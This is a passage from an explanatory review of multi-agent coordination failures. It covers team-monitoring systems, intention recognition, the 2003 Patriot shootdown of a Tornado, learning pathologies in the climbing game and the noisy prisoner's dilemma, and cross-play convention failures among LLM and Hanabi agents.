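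The guarantee assumes that each monitor's list of explanations always includes the true plan, that every member can observe the key agents, and that the team does not divide into sub-teams with different team plans. Where two plans look the same for every member, two agents can follow different plans while each thinks the other agrees. Kaminka and Tambe suggest that designers find such points in advance and require agents to send a message there. The method also detects only disagreement, so if all three pilots miss the way-point, they fly on together without raising an alarm.

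After detecting a disagreement, a pilot looks for its cause by inferring what its teammate must believe. For instance, a teammate that has just started waiting must believe it has reached the way-point. If the pilot believes otherwise, it has found the source of the disagreement and can start waiting too. This diagnosis failed whenever the monitoring agent had guessed the wrong plan. In one test, neither attacker responded to the scout's call to join it, and the scout guessed that headquarters had ordered them to halt. The scout was right that something had gone wrong, but with that diagnosis it might not think to repeat its message.

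Kaminka and Tambe also measured how long disagreements lasted in simulated soccer, using logs of the players' actual plans. Games ran for 6,000 time steps. When their 1997 team played without messages, three of its defenders took an average of 57.5 steps to agree again after one of them switched plans. With messages they took 6.8. The 1998 team's players were better at monitoring the field, and its defenders took 13.0 steps without messages and 4.0 with them. Against the same opponent, the 1997 team lost by an average of 4.4 goals without messages and 3.4 with them. The 1998 team's results with and without messages differed by only 0.6 goals, which could be chance. Better awareness of the field seems to have partly made up for the lack of messages.

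### Listening in on a team

A monitor too far away to watch a team may still be able to overhear its messages. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a system that followed a simulated evacuation by a team of 11 to 20 agents running on computers across the United States. Regular status reports from 11 agents would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, and reporting only changes of plan would have taken about 2,000. The agents exchanged only about 100 messages to coordinate with each other, and Overseer had to work from those.

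Overseer identified the team's state correctly less than 4% of the time when it modelled each agent separately. Kaminka and colleagues improved its accuracy by adding knowledge about how teams work. If one member of a group announced a plan, Overseer treated the rest of the group as following it too. It also estimated how long each plan usually lasts and learned which changes of plan the team normally announces.

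An observer that knows what a team normally announces can treat silence as evidence. Suppose a team is equally likely to still be flying or to have begun landing, and that Overseer would overhear a landing announcement 90% of the time. If it hears nothing, the probability that the team has begun landing drops from 50% to about 9%.

With all these methods combined, accuracy averaged 84% across ten runs, ranging from 72 to 97%. Kaminka and colleagues then hid 10% of the messages from Overseer in three of the runs. Accuracy fell by less than 8% in two of them and by slightly more than 10% in the third. Five novices who read all the messages averaged at most 70% in any run. Overseer beat a human expert in two of the three runs but did much worse in the other, though the expert was the paper's first author and already knew those runs.

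The assumption that group members agree improves accuracy, but it is least reliable when coordination fails. Overseer's most efficient version uses a single model for the whole team, so it can't represent a group in which one member has moved on to the next plan and the others haven't, as happened at the missed way-point. Additional checks can detect many of these splits. The learned announcements were also less useful in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding, because Overseer had learned them from successful runs.

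Monitoring gets harder as teams grow. If each pilot can follow one of four plans, three pilots have 64 possible combinations of plans, and 20 pilots have more than a trillion. In either team, everyone follows the same plan in only four of these combinations. *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams* (Kaminka, 2008) presents YOYO, an algorithm that stores only the combinations in which the team agrees. Its running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, and Kaminka tested it on problems with thousands of agents. A single monitor using YOYO raises no false alarms but can miss disagreements.

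In a large team, there is also too much for any member to watch everybody. In the earlier proof, every member watches every key agent. Kaminka proves that it is enough for the key agents to watch one another and for everyone else to watch one key agent each. In a team of 1,000 with ten key agents, this reduces the number of pairs in which one agent watches another from 9,990 to 1,080. If a team has too few key agents, a member can become one by broadcasting what it is doing.

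### Recognising intentions during the task

An observer can correctly identify what others are doing but too late to help. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026), an observer watched two teams of simulated agents build stacks, and had to work out who was on which team and what each team was building. By the end, it was right in every test condition. On average, it took 1.6 steps to identify the teams but 6.4 steps to identify both the teams and their goals, in runs that lasted an average of 7.0 steps. At the highest noise level, identifying both took 7.2 of 8.4 steps. An assistant that waited for the full answer would have had about one step left to help.

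A robot can work out what a teammate is doing sooner by choosing its own actions to make the teammate's goal clearer. In the experiments in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a robot cooked with a person who could be making any of up to 30 recipes and could switch partway through. The robot learns little from seeing the person chop vegetables, because they could be making a salad or a stew. It therefore takes on steps that many recipes share, which leaves the person with steps that reveal more about what they are making.

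The robot also keeps track of which of the person's past actions might belong to the current recipe. It concludes that the person has switched recipes when no set of actions it is tracking fits any recipe in its library, as it would if someone who had been making a salad reached for chocolate. The robot settled on the new goal quickly and finished tasks sooner than robots using three other methods. Its library doesn't include every way of making each dish, so it could mistake an unfamiliar way of making a salad for a change of recipe.

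An agent can also act on an uncertain reading and keep checking it. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot arm that pushes connectors together after a person has aligned them. If a push fails, the person reaches for the arm to guide it by hand, but a hand that is only passing by can look the same. Once the probability that the person wants to guide the arm has stayed above 0.9 for half a second, the arm moves towards the hand. If the probability that the hand is heading elsewhere then stays above 0.8 for more than a second, the arm goes back to work. In a user study, the arm moved less and applied less force during these false alarms than when people really wanted to guide it. A false alarm does little harm here because the arm can correct itself before anyone touches it.

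In simulations in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots divided tasks between them when they could tell what the others intended, and completed the same tasks more than once when they couldn't. In a laboratory trial, three wheeled robots met at one of two equally distant points without exchanging messages. These demonstrations do not establish how often such robots misread one another.

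Telling a teammate what goals an agent has inferred may not improve the team's performance. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai and Mirsky (2025) compared an agent that showed people which goals it thought they might be pursuing, one that did so only on request, and one that did not infer goals. Seeing the agent's inferences helped some people adapt their strategies and made the work feel more collaborative, but it did not significantly improve task performance or overall satisfaction.

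### An allied aircraft classified as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lets readers separate the computer's error from the battery crew's.

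The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its base fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

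The computer also received no reply from the Tornado's IFF, which had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. A reply to the battery's encrypted signal would have prevented the misclassification. All Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

The crew wrongly accepted the computer's classification and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had emphasized reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through another battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

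Official accounts differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, and said the battery's crew followed the rules and were not negligent. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, but that no single cause was to blame. The British board listed eight contributory factors.

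*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) examines decisions that developers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but operator training and procedures did not reflect this. Hawley, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

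The crew also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Suppose a classifier detects all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. With one error in 1,000 flights, more than four fifths would be wrong. These error rates are illustrative, but Hawley reports that 2 of the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged in the war were friendly aircraft. One was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

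A crew that thinks a missile is coming towards it has good reason to fire even if the probability that it is a missile is low, since failing to stop a real one could kill them. This makes it all the more important that the probability is accurate. The battery checked the Tornado's IFF and got no reply, but the computer had already used the missing reply as one of its reasons for suspecting a missile, so counting it again added no new evidence. Data from another radar or from headquarters could have provided more independent evidence.

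The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and improving the information shared between air defence systems. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm after take-off that its IFF was working, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure.

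## Taking a teammate's slips and experiments for its settled behaviour

The Patriot battery's computer misclassified the Tornado, but an observer can also identify an action correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the action was partly random. A teammate that is still learning tries things it will soon give up. One that has finished learning can still do something it didn't intend because of random error, called execution noise. A partner that mistakes either kind of action for settled behaviour may adapt to something that won't last.

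### Learning alongside a beginner

Agents trained by reinforcement learning find out which actions are good by exploring, which means trying actions that don't currently look best and seeing what reward follows. When two agents learn together, each one's exploration changes the other's rewards. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a "climbing game" to show what can go wrong. Two agents each choose one of three actions simultaneously, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions chosen.

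| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both play A. But if agent 2 is a beginner that chooses at random, A earns agent 1 an average of (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33, B earns −5.67 and C earns 1.67, so agent 1 plays C instead of A. Agent 2's averages for A, B and C are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also plays C.

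These averages are accurate for a partner that chooses at random. The mistake is to treat them as facts about the actions themselves, when the partner will soon stop choosing at random. The name for this is relative overgeneralisation. As *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it, agents settle on an inferior equilibrium because its actions pay better on average against an arbitrary choice by the partner. (An equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing alone.)

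The agents do improve a little from there. While both play C they get 5, and agent 1 eventually discovers that B yields 6 against C. Once agent 1 plays B, agent 2 can raise the payoff to 7 by also playing B. They stop there, because an agent that tries A alone now gets −30. Claus and Boutilier's learners took this route and stayed at 7. For A to be agent 1's best choice, agent 2 would have to play A more than about 61% of the time, if it divided its other moves evenly between B and C, but an agent that has just started learning plays A 33% of the time.

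Seeing the partner's actions does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which observe only their own action and the reward, with joint-action learners, which also observe the partner's action and learn a value for each of the nine cells. A joint-action learner can learn that A with A is worth 11, but it weights each cell by how often its partner has chosen that action so far, which gives much the same averages as an independent learner's. More recent training methods often use a centralised critic, a component that evaluates all the agents' actions together. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a centralised critic does not help the agents cooperate in the climbing game either, because each agent's expected learning signal is the same without it.

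The noise also grows with the size of the team. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) points out that if each of *n* agents explores with probability *e*, the probability that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an exploration rate of 10%, this probability is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

### Giving bad results less weight

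An ordinary learner keeps a score *Q* for each action and, after a reward *r*, moves the score part of the way towards it:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

Hysteretic learning uses this rate α only when the reward is higher than the score, and a smaller rate β when it is lower. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that β is smaller because a low reward may be due to the other agents' actions. Suppose an agent has learned that A is worth 11, and its partner then tries B, which gives a reward of −30. With α = 0.3, that one reward lowers the score for A to −1.3, and C looks better. With β = 0.03, the score falls only to about 9.8.

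In lenient learning, an agent ignores many low rewards early on and fewer as learning proceeds, when its partner should be exploring less.

The next table shows how several such rules score agent 1's actions when its partner chooses at random. The hysteretic scores are the values at which upward and downward corrections balance.

| How agent 1 scores an action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
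| Hysteretic, β half of α | −1.6 | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic, β a tenth of α | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Lenient, average of the best reward in every five | 9.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Best reward ever received | 11 | 7 | 5 |

A moderately hysteretic learner still picks C. The more optimistic rules all put A first.

Optimism fails when rewards are random. Suppose that B with B gives a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 7. An agent that remembers only the best reward values this pairing at 14 and prefers it to A with A. A hysteretic learner whose β is a tenth of α would also overvalue it, at about 12.7, once both agents had settled on B. Matignon and colleagues discuss variants of the climbing game with random rewards because a learner has to work out how much of the variation comes from the game and how much from its teammate. A lenient learner can correct itself because it eventually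 stops ignoring the zeros. But if it stops while its partner is still exploring heavily, it makes the original mistake of treating that exploration as settled behaviour. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) designed a lenient algorithm to handle both problems, and it placed in the top rank more often than any algorithm they compared it with.

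Optimistic agents, which judge each action by its best case, can also fail to coordinate when two plans are equally good. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the agents get 10 if both play A or both play C, and a penalty if one plays A and the other C. With a penalty of −10, optimistic agents did badly because A and C looked equally good to both. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to match them reached one of the two best outcomes every time.

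Newer methods build optimism into the algorithms that train neural networks. In a repeated climbing game, the method in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) earned 275, while three others earned between 150 and 175. These totals are in the same ratio as payoffs of 11, 7 and 6, so the other methods apparently settled on the same outcome as Claus and Boutilier's learners or one that paid slightly less. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) instead trained agents first on versions of the task with altered rewards, then on the real one.

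Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a mathematical basis. In a one-step game, their rule replaces the average reward with

(1/κ) ln E[exp(κ*r*)],

where E is the average over the partner's choices. A larger κ gives more weight to high rewards, and as κ approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary average. With κ = 0.2, the climbing game's actions score 6.0, 4.5 and 2.3, so A comes first. In a small grid world with a similar trap, ordinary learners mostly ended up at the inferior equilibrium and optimistic ones at the best. The gain was slight in a harder task, in which two agents keep a ball centred on a table they both control. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary learning 167.1. The optimistic agents' results varied less between runs, with a standard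 deviation of 1.6 compared with 4.1 for ordinary learners.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) points the other way. Its risk-averse agents coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by a standard method did. The two findings are compatible. Optimism pays while a partner is still learning and can be drawn towards the best plan, but a stranger that has already settled on B will turn every attempt at A into −30. (The next two sections are about such strangers.)

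### How one misread move becomes a feud

A random action can do more lasting damage between agents whose goals partly conflict, because the other agent may take it for bad faith. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

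*Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an implementation error, or execution noise, a player means to do one thing and does another. In a perception error, the player does what it meant to do but the other player observes it wrongly. Both players have seen the same move after an implementation error, even if they disagree about why it was made, but after a perception error they remember different moves.

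Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and player 2 misreads one cooperative move as a defection. In the next round, player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates. Player 1 then retaliates while player 2 goes back to cooperating. They keep alternating like this, with an average payoff of 2.5 each, until there is another error. That error is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation.

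The table shows what two tit-for-tat players do next, depending on who misreads the current round. C stands for cooperate, D for defect, and player 1's move comes first.

| This round | Nobody misreads | Player 1 misreads | Player 2 misreads | Both misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | DC | CD | DD |
| CD | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| DC | CD | DD | CC | DC |
| DD | DD | CD | DC | CC |

Every outcome appears exactly once in each column. So if the players spend a quarter of their time in each outcome, the errors will keep it that way, and over a long enough game they will reach this split. Their average is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if they tossed coins, instead of 3. A lower error rate delays the first feud but does not raise the long-run average. Execution noise leads to the same result, because a player that slips makes the same move as one that has misread.

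More forgiving strategies end feuds sooner. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. One slip leads to nine retaliations on average if it forgives 10% of defections, and two if it forgives a third. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an opponent can defect every other round without being punished. A contrite player cooperates after its own mistake and accepts the punishment, but it has to know that it made one, so contrition doesn't help after a perception error, when the punished player has done nothing wrong.

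Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both get 1 in the next round, so they return to cooperating.

### Accident or intention

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe a program that considers whether a particular defection was an accident, which a player that forgives at random doesn't do. They take the idea from a British officer's story of trench warfare, in which German infantrymen called across to apologise for a salvo from their own artillery. The British had reason to believe them because the infantry had kept the peace until then.

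The program looks for fixed rules in the other player's behaviour, such as "after we both cooperate, it cooperates again", and adopts a rule once the player has followed it several times in a row. When a move breaks a rule, the program keeps the rule for now and counts the violation. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a limit, the program treats the player's behaviour as changed and starts learning new rules.

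Waiting a few rounds soon helps show whether a player has made errors or changed its rule. If each move has a 10% chance of error, a player that still follows a rule has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it four times in a row, compared with 66% for a player that has reversed the rule. Two violations in a row are much weaker evidence of a reversal. Au and Nau calculated that a 200-round game had an 84% chance of including errors in two consecutive rounds, and their most successful version used a limit of four.

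They entered nine versions in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, 200-round games and a 10% error rate. Seven finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that were each boosted by a team of helpers sacrificing their own scores. The last two columns of this table cover only games against the 105 programs that were not part of such teams.

| Program | Average score | Rank | Both cooperated | Cooperated while the other defected |
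|---|---|---|---|---|
| Au and Nau's best version | 408.0 | 3 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 388.4 | 30 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 388.2 | 33 | 33% | 20% |

Au and Nau's program cooperated about as successfully as tit-for-two-tats, but other players took advantage of it less often. It works best against players with consistent habits, which were common in the tournament. Au and Nau acknowledge that it could not detect a "hypocrite" that played tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defected on purpose.

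### When both players infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, replace the counting with Bayes' rule. In their model, each player's intended move flips with probability ε. The agent treats the move it sees as noisy evidence of the other player's hidden intention. It knows ε and learns during play how the other player's intentions depend on the previous round. It chooses its moves partly for their payoff and partly for what it can learn from them. Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with a simpler one that takes every move at face value.

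Let *p* be the probability that the other player intends to cooperate again after a round in which both did. If the agent then sees a defection, the probability that it was a slip is

ε*p* / (ε*p* + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*)).

This is above one half when *p* is greater than 1 − ε. For a fixed *p*, more noise makes a slip a more plausible explanation. But the agent has to learn *p* from experience, and when two of these agents play each other, noise lowers *p*.

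| Slip rate ε | Learned *p* | Probability that a defection was a slip | *p*⁵ | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 25% |

The agents plan five rounds ahead, so they also need to know how likely the other player is to intend cooperation in all five, which is *p*⁵. Mahadew and Shock place the critical noise level where this probability falls below one half, between 0.10 and 0.15, and cooperation collapsed in the same range. The observed cooperation rates closely match *p*⁵, but three data points are too few to establish that one determines the other.

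The agents collapse even though a five-round pattern of moves separates a cooperative player from a hostile one almost perfectly at all three noise levels. The collapse starts when a run of slips convinces one agent that the other has turned hostile, so it defects on purpose. The other agent correctly infers that this defection was intended and retaliates. Both then learn a lower value of *p*, which makes each of them quicker to suspect the other next time. The simpler agents declined gradually as noise increased, and above the critical level they scored better than these agents.

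Against tit-for-tat there was no collapse, because tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule and has no beliefs to revise. Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intentions gave a consistent advantage against it, but the advantage may be small. In their shorter tuning runs, with the settings they went on to use, the two kinds of agent never differed by more than 0.05 points a round, and neither was always ahead. Against win-stay lose-shift, both kinds learned to exploit the strategy by defecting constantly. Win-stay lose-shift then alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the exploiter gets 5 and 1 points in turn, an average of 3. The inferring agent did slightly worse because it took longer to stop giving its opponent the benefit of the doubt.

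The critical level varies with what agents initially expect. At a slip rate of 0.15, agents that began by expecting the other player to return cooperation cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for agents with no initial expectation. Revising beliefs less often also helped. In the tuning runs at a slip rate of 0.10, agents that updated their model of the other player every 50 rounds cooperated 74% of the time, compared with 17% for those that updated it every 5 rounds. The comparison with the simpler agent is somewhat uneven, since only the inferring agent was told the true slip rate.

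### Slips between agents with the same goal

Mahadew and Shock also tested their agents in a stag hunt, where neither player can gain by letting down a partner that is hunting the stag. Each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. In this game, the advantage of inferring intentions largely disappeared, and so did the sudden collapse. The players' goals are still not identical, because their payoffs differ when only one hunts the stag.

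If the whole team shares one reward, retaliation is pointless because it lowers the retaliating agent's reward as much as its target's. A teammate also has no motive to disguise a defection as a slip. The feuds and the need to balance forgiveness against exploitation are therefore problems for agents with mixed motives. Relative overgeneralisation, by contrast, arises when rewards are fully shared. Au and Nau's question also applies to these teams, because an agent should respond differently to a slip than to a lasting change in its teammate's policy.

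In the climbing game, for example, suppose two trained agents are playing A together when agent 2 plays B. Let *q* be the probability that agent 2 has switched to B for good. Ignoring later slips, the team's expected payoff in the next round is 11 − 41*q* if agent 1 plays A, −30 + 37*q* if it plays B, and 0 if it plays C. Agent 1 should therefore stay with A if *q* is below about 0.27, move to B if it is above about 0.81, and play C in between.

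Suppose agent 2 plays B by mistake 10% of the time, and there was a 1% chance that it had switched to B before the first deviation. After one B, the probability *q* that it has switched is about 0.09, and agent 1 should keep playing A. After two in a row, *q* is about 0.5, and agent 1 should play C, which carries no penalty whichever explanation is right. After three, *q* is about 0.91, and agent 1 should switch to B too.

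## Why partners trained apart read the same action differently

A slip is random, so a teammate that makes one will usually go back to what it was doing. Other teammates consistently act differently from what their partner expects because they follow a different convention. A convention is a shared but arbitrary way of acting or interpreting actions, such as the American or Indian rules for making way for emergency vehicles. Agents that learn together develop matching conventions, but agents that learn separately may not.

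### How self-play produces private conventions

Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Training searches for a pair of policies, π¹ for the first role and π² for the second, that maximises the expected total reward, J(π¹, π²). This objective includes no extra reward for choosing a convention that an outsider would guess.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play learn to choose the same 1-point lever, but nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so separate training runs settle on different ones. If each run settles on one of the nine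 at random, two agents from different runs score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that both can single out.

Cross-play tests reveal this weakness by pairing agents from separate training runs or different developers. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* as

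J(*i*, *j*) = ½ E[J(π*ᵢ*¹, π*ⱼ*²) + J(π*ⱼ*¹, π*ᵢ*²)].

The subscript identifies the agent and the superscript its role. The formula averages over both ways of assigning the roles, and E is the average over the policies the agents might produce. Agent *i*'s self-play score is J(π*ᵢ*¹, π*ᵢ*²), also averaged over those policies. If agents score much higher in self-play than in cross-play, they are probably relying on conventions that their new partners don't share.

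### A light with two meanings

The game Cat and Dog reduces the problem to a single signal. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to name it. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can also end the game, or give up 5 points to remove the wall.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Team's total |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | None | 1 |
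| Removes the wall | Sees the animal and names it | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

An agent for which "on" means cat scores 10 when paired with a copy of itself, and so does an agent for which "on" means dog. If these two agents play together, every guess is wrong and their cross-play score is −10.

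Suppose Alice has no idea which reading Bob uses. If she signals and he guesses, the team's expected score is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Removing the wall guarantees 5. If *p* is the probability that Bob shares Alice's reading, the expected score from signaling and guessing is 20*p* − 10, which is higher than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75.

Hayler and colleagues gave language models the rules and asked them to play well with independently developed partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognized that removing the wall was safe and that neither reading of the light was inherently better, but it tried for the 10 points anyway. It turned on the light to mean cat, pairing the "action" with the first animal. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as a natural warning and guessed dog without considering the option of declining to guess.

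Gemini 3 Pro used the same reading consistently, so it coordinated well with itself. Several other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. Their signal contained no information about the animal, so even a copy of the model could not have decoded it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess from a signal as Bob.

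More reasoning helped some models but not others. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at its highest setting, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2. GPT models also removed the wall more often when the rules described a choice between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off, even though the payoffs were the same.

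The researchers also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This should have made signalling safer, since a model that always reads a signal the same way can expect its copy to do so too. GPT-5.2 did signal more, and removed the wall only about 5% of the time. But it turned the light on for both animals, so it acted as if it had a consistent reading even though it didn't.

These failures could come from poor reasoning about how the partner will read the light, or from not noticing that the players never agreed on what it means. Hayler and colleagues think both contribute, but their experiments cannot separate the two. In the game above, Gemini 3 Pro did recognise that its choice was arbitrary, so that failure wasn't simply a matter of not noticing. The researchers also found that models were strongly averse to giving up the 5 points, which may have pushed them towards signalling.

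### Nine games and a shared instruction

Hayler and colleagues tested pairs of agents in nine small games, each built around a particular coordination problem. They then added an instruction to the prompts, called a coordination-friendly definition, that tells agents to avoid any signal that could just as well mean something else and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. The idea is that developers who cannot coordinate their agents' strategies could still agree to give them the same general principles.

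The table shows how often pairs failed badly before and after the researchers added the instruction. In Cat and Dog, for example, a score of 0 or less counts as a failure.

| Game | What the pair has to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Convey which animal is there | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Convey which lever is correct, over ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
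| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, but the sender doesn't know which signal its button produces | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Convey a hidden card through a move | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
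| Matrix Game | Choose a row and column that pay off together | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers | Choose the same lever, over ten rounds, without shared labels | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Hayler and colleagues expected almost no failures in games this simple, so they consider the original failure rates high in seven of the nine. Both agents in each pair were the same model, so the table doesn't show how often different models fail with each other.

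The instruction worked best in Cat and Dog. In a separate test with four models and only five games per pairing, all 16 pairings scored exactly 5 with the instruction, compared with an average of about 3.3 without it. Examples of good coordination in other games helped less reliably than the instruction.

The instruction can also make agents too cautious. Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, so agents can learn what a signal means from earlier rounds. Without the instruction, Grok pairs averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and GPT pairs 82.7. With it, they chose the equivalent of removing the wall in every round and scored 50. Their failure rate fell to zero, but they stopped using a convention that had been working. In Brittle Bridge, agents sometimes got stuck waiting for each other to go first.

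Hayler and colleagues prefer this caution to relying on arbitrary conventions. That makes sense when a single mistake is catastrophic, but in the ten-round game the bolder pairs did much better on average.

In another set of tests, the models wrote programs that specified how both players should act. In Cat and Dog, these programs averaged 9.75 in self-play but −0.51 with programs written by other models. Many programs put the options in order to avoid an arbitrary choice, but the orders differed. Some paired cat with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired cat with "off". An alphabetical rule could also produce a different order in another language, since dog comes after cat in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German. The instruction raised the programs' cross-play score in Cat and Dog to 4.46, but did little in most other games.

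Shared associations can still make a good convention. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, which has two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, programs from different models averaged 9.53. They generally matched the letter A with card 1 and C with card 2. When the instruction discouraged them from relying on such codes, their average fell to 7.10.

### A hint that cost the team its only life

The card game Hanabi poses the same problem over many moves. Its 50 cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team has to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

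- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a stack;
- discards a card, which recovers one of the team's eight hint tokens;
- spends a token on a hint, naming a colour or number and pointing out all the partner's cards that match.

The maximum score is 25. Under the standard rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the same self-play method but different networks or random starting points. The agents scored an average of 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

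Agents with more similar training may coordinate better with each other and still do badly with people. One self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting points. With 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, it averaged 9.15. (The next section covers training methods that avoid such private codes.)

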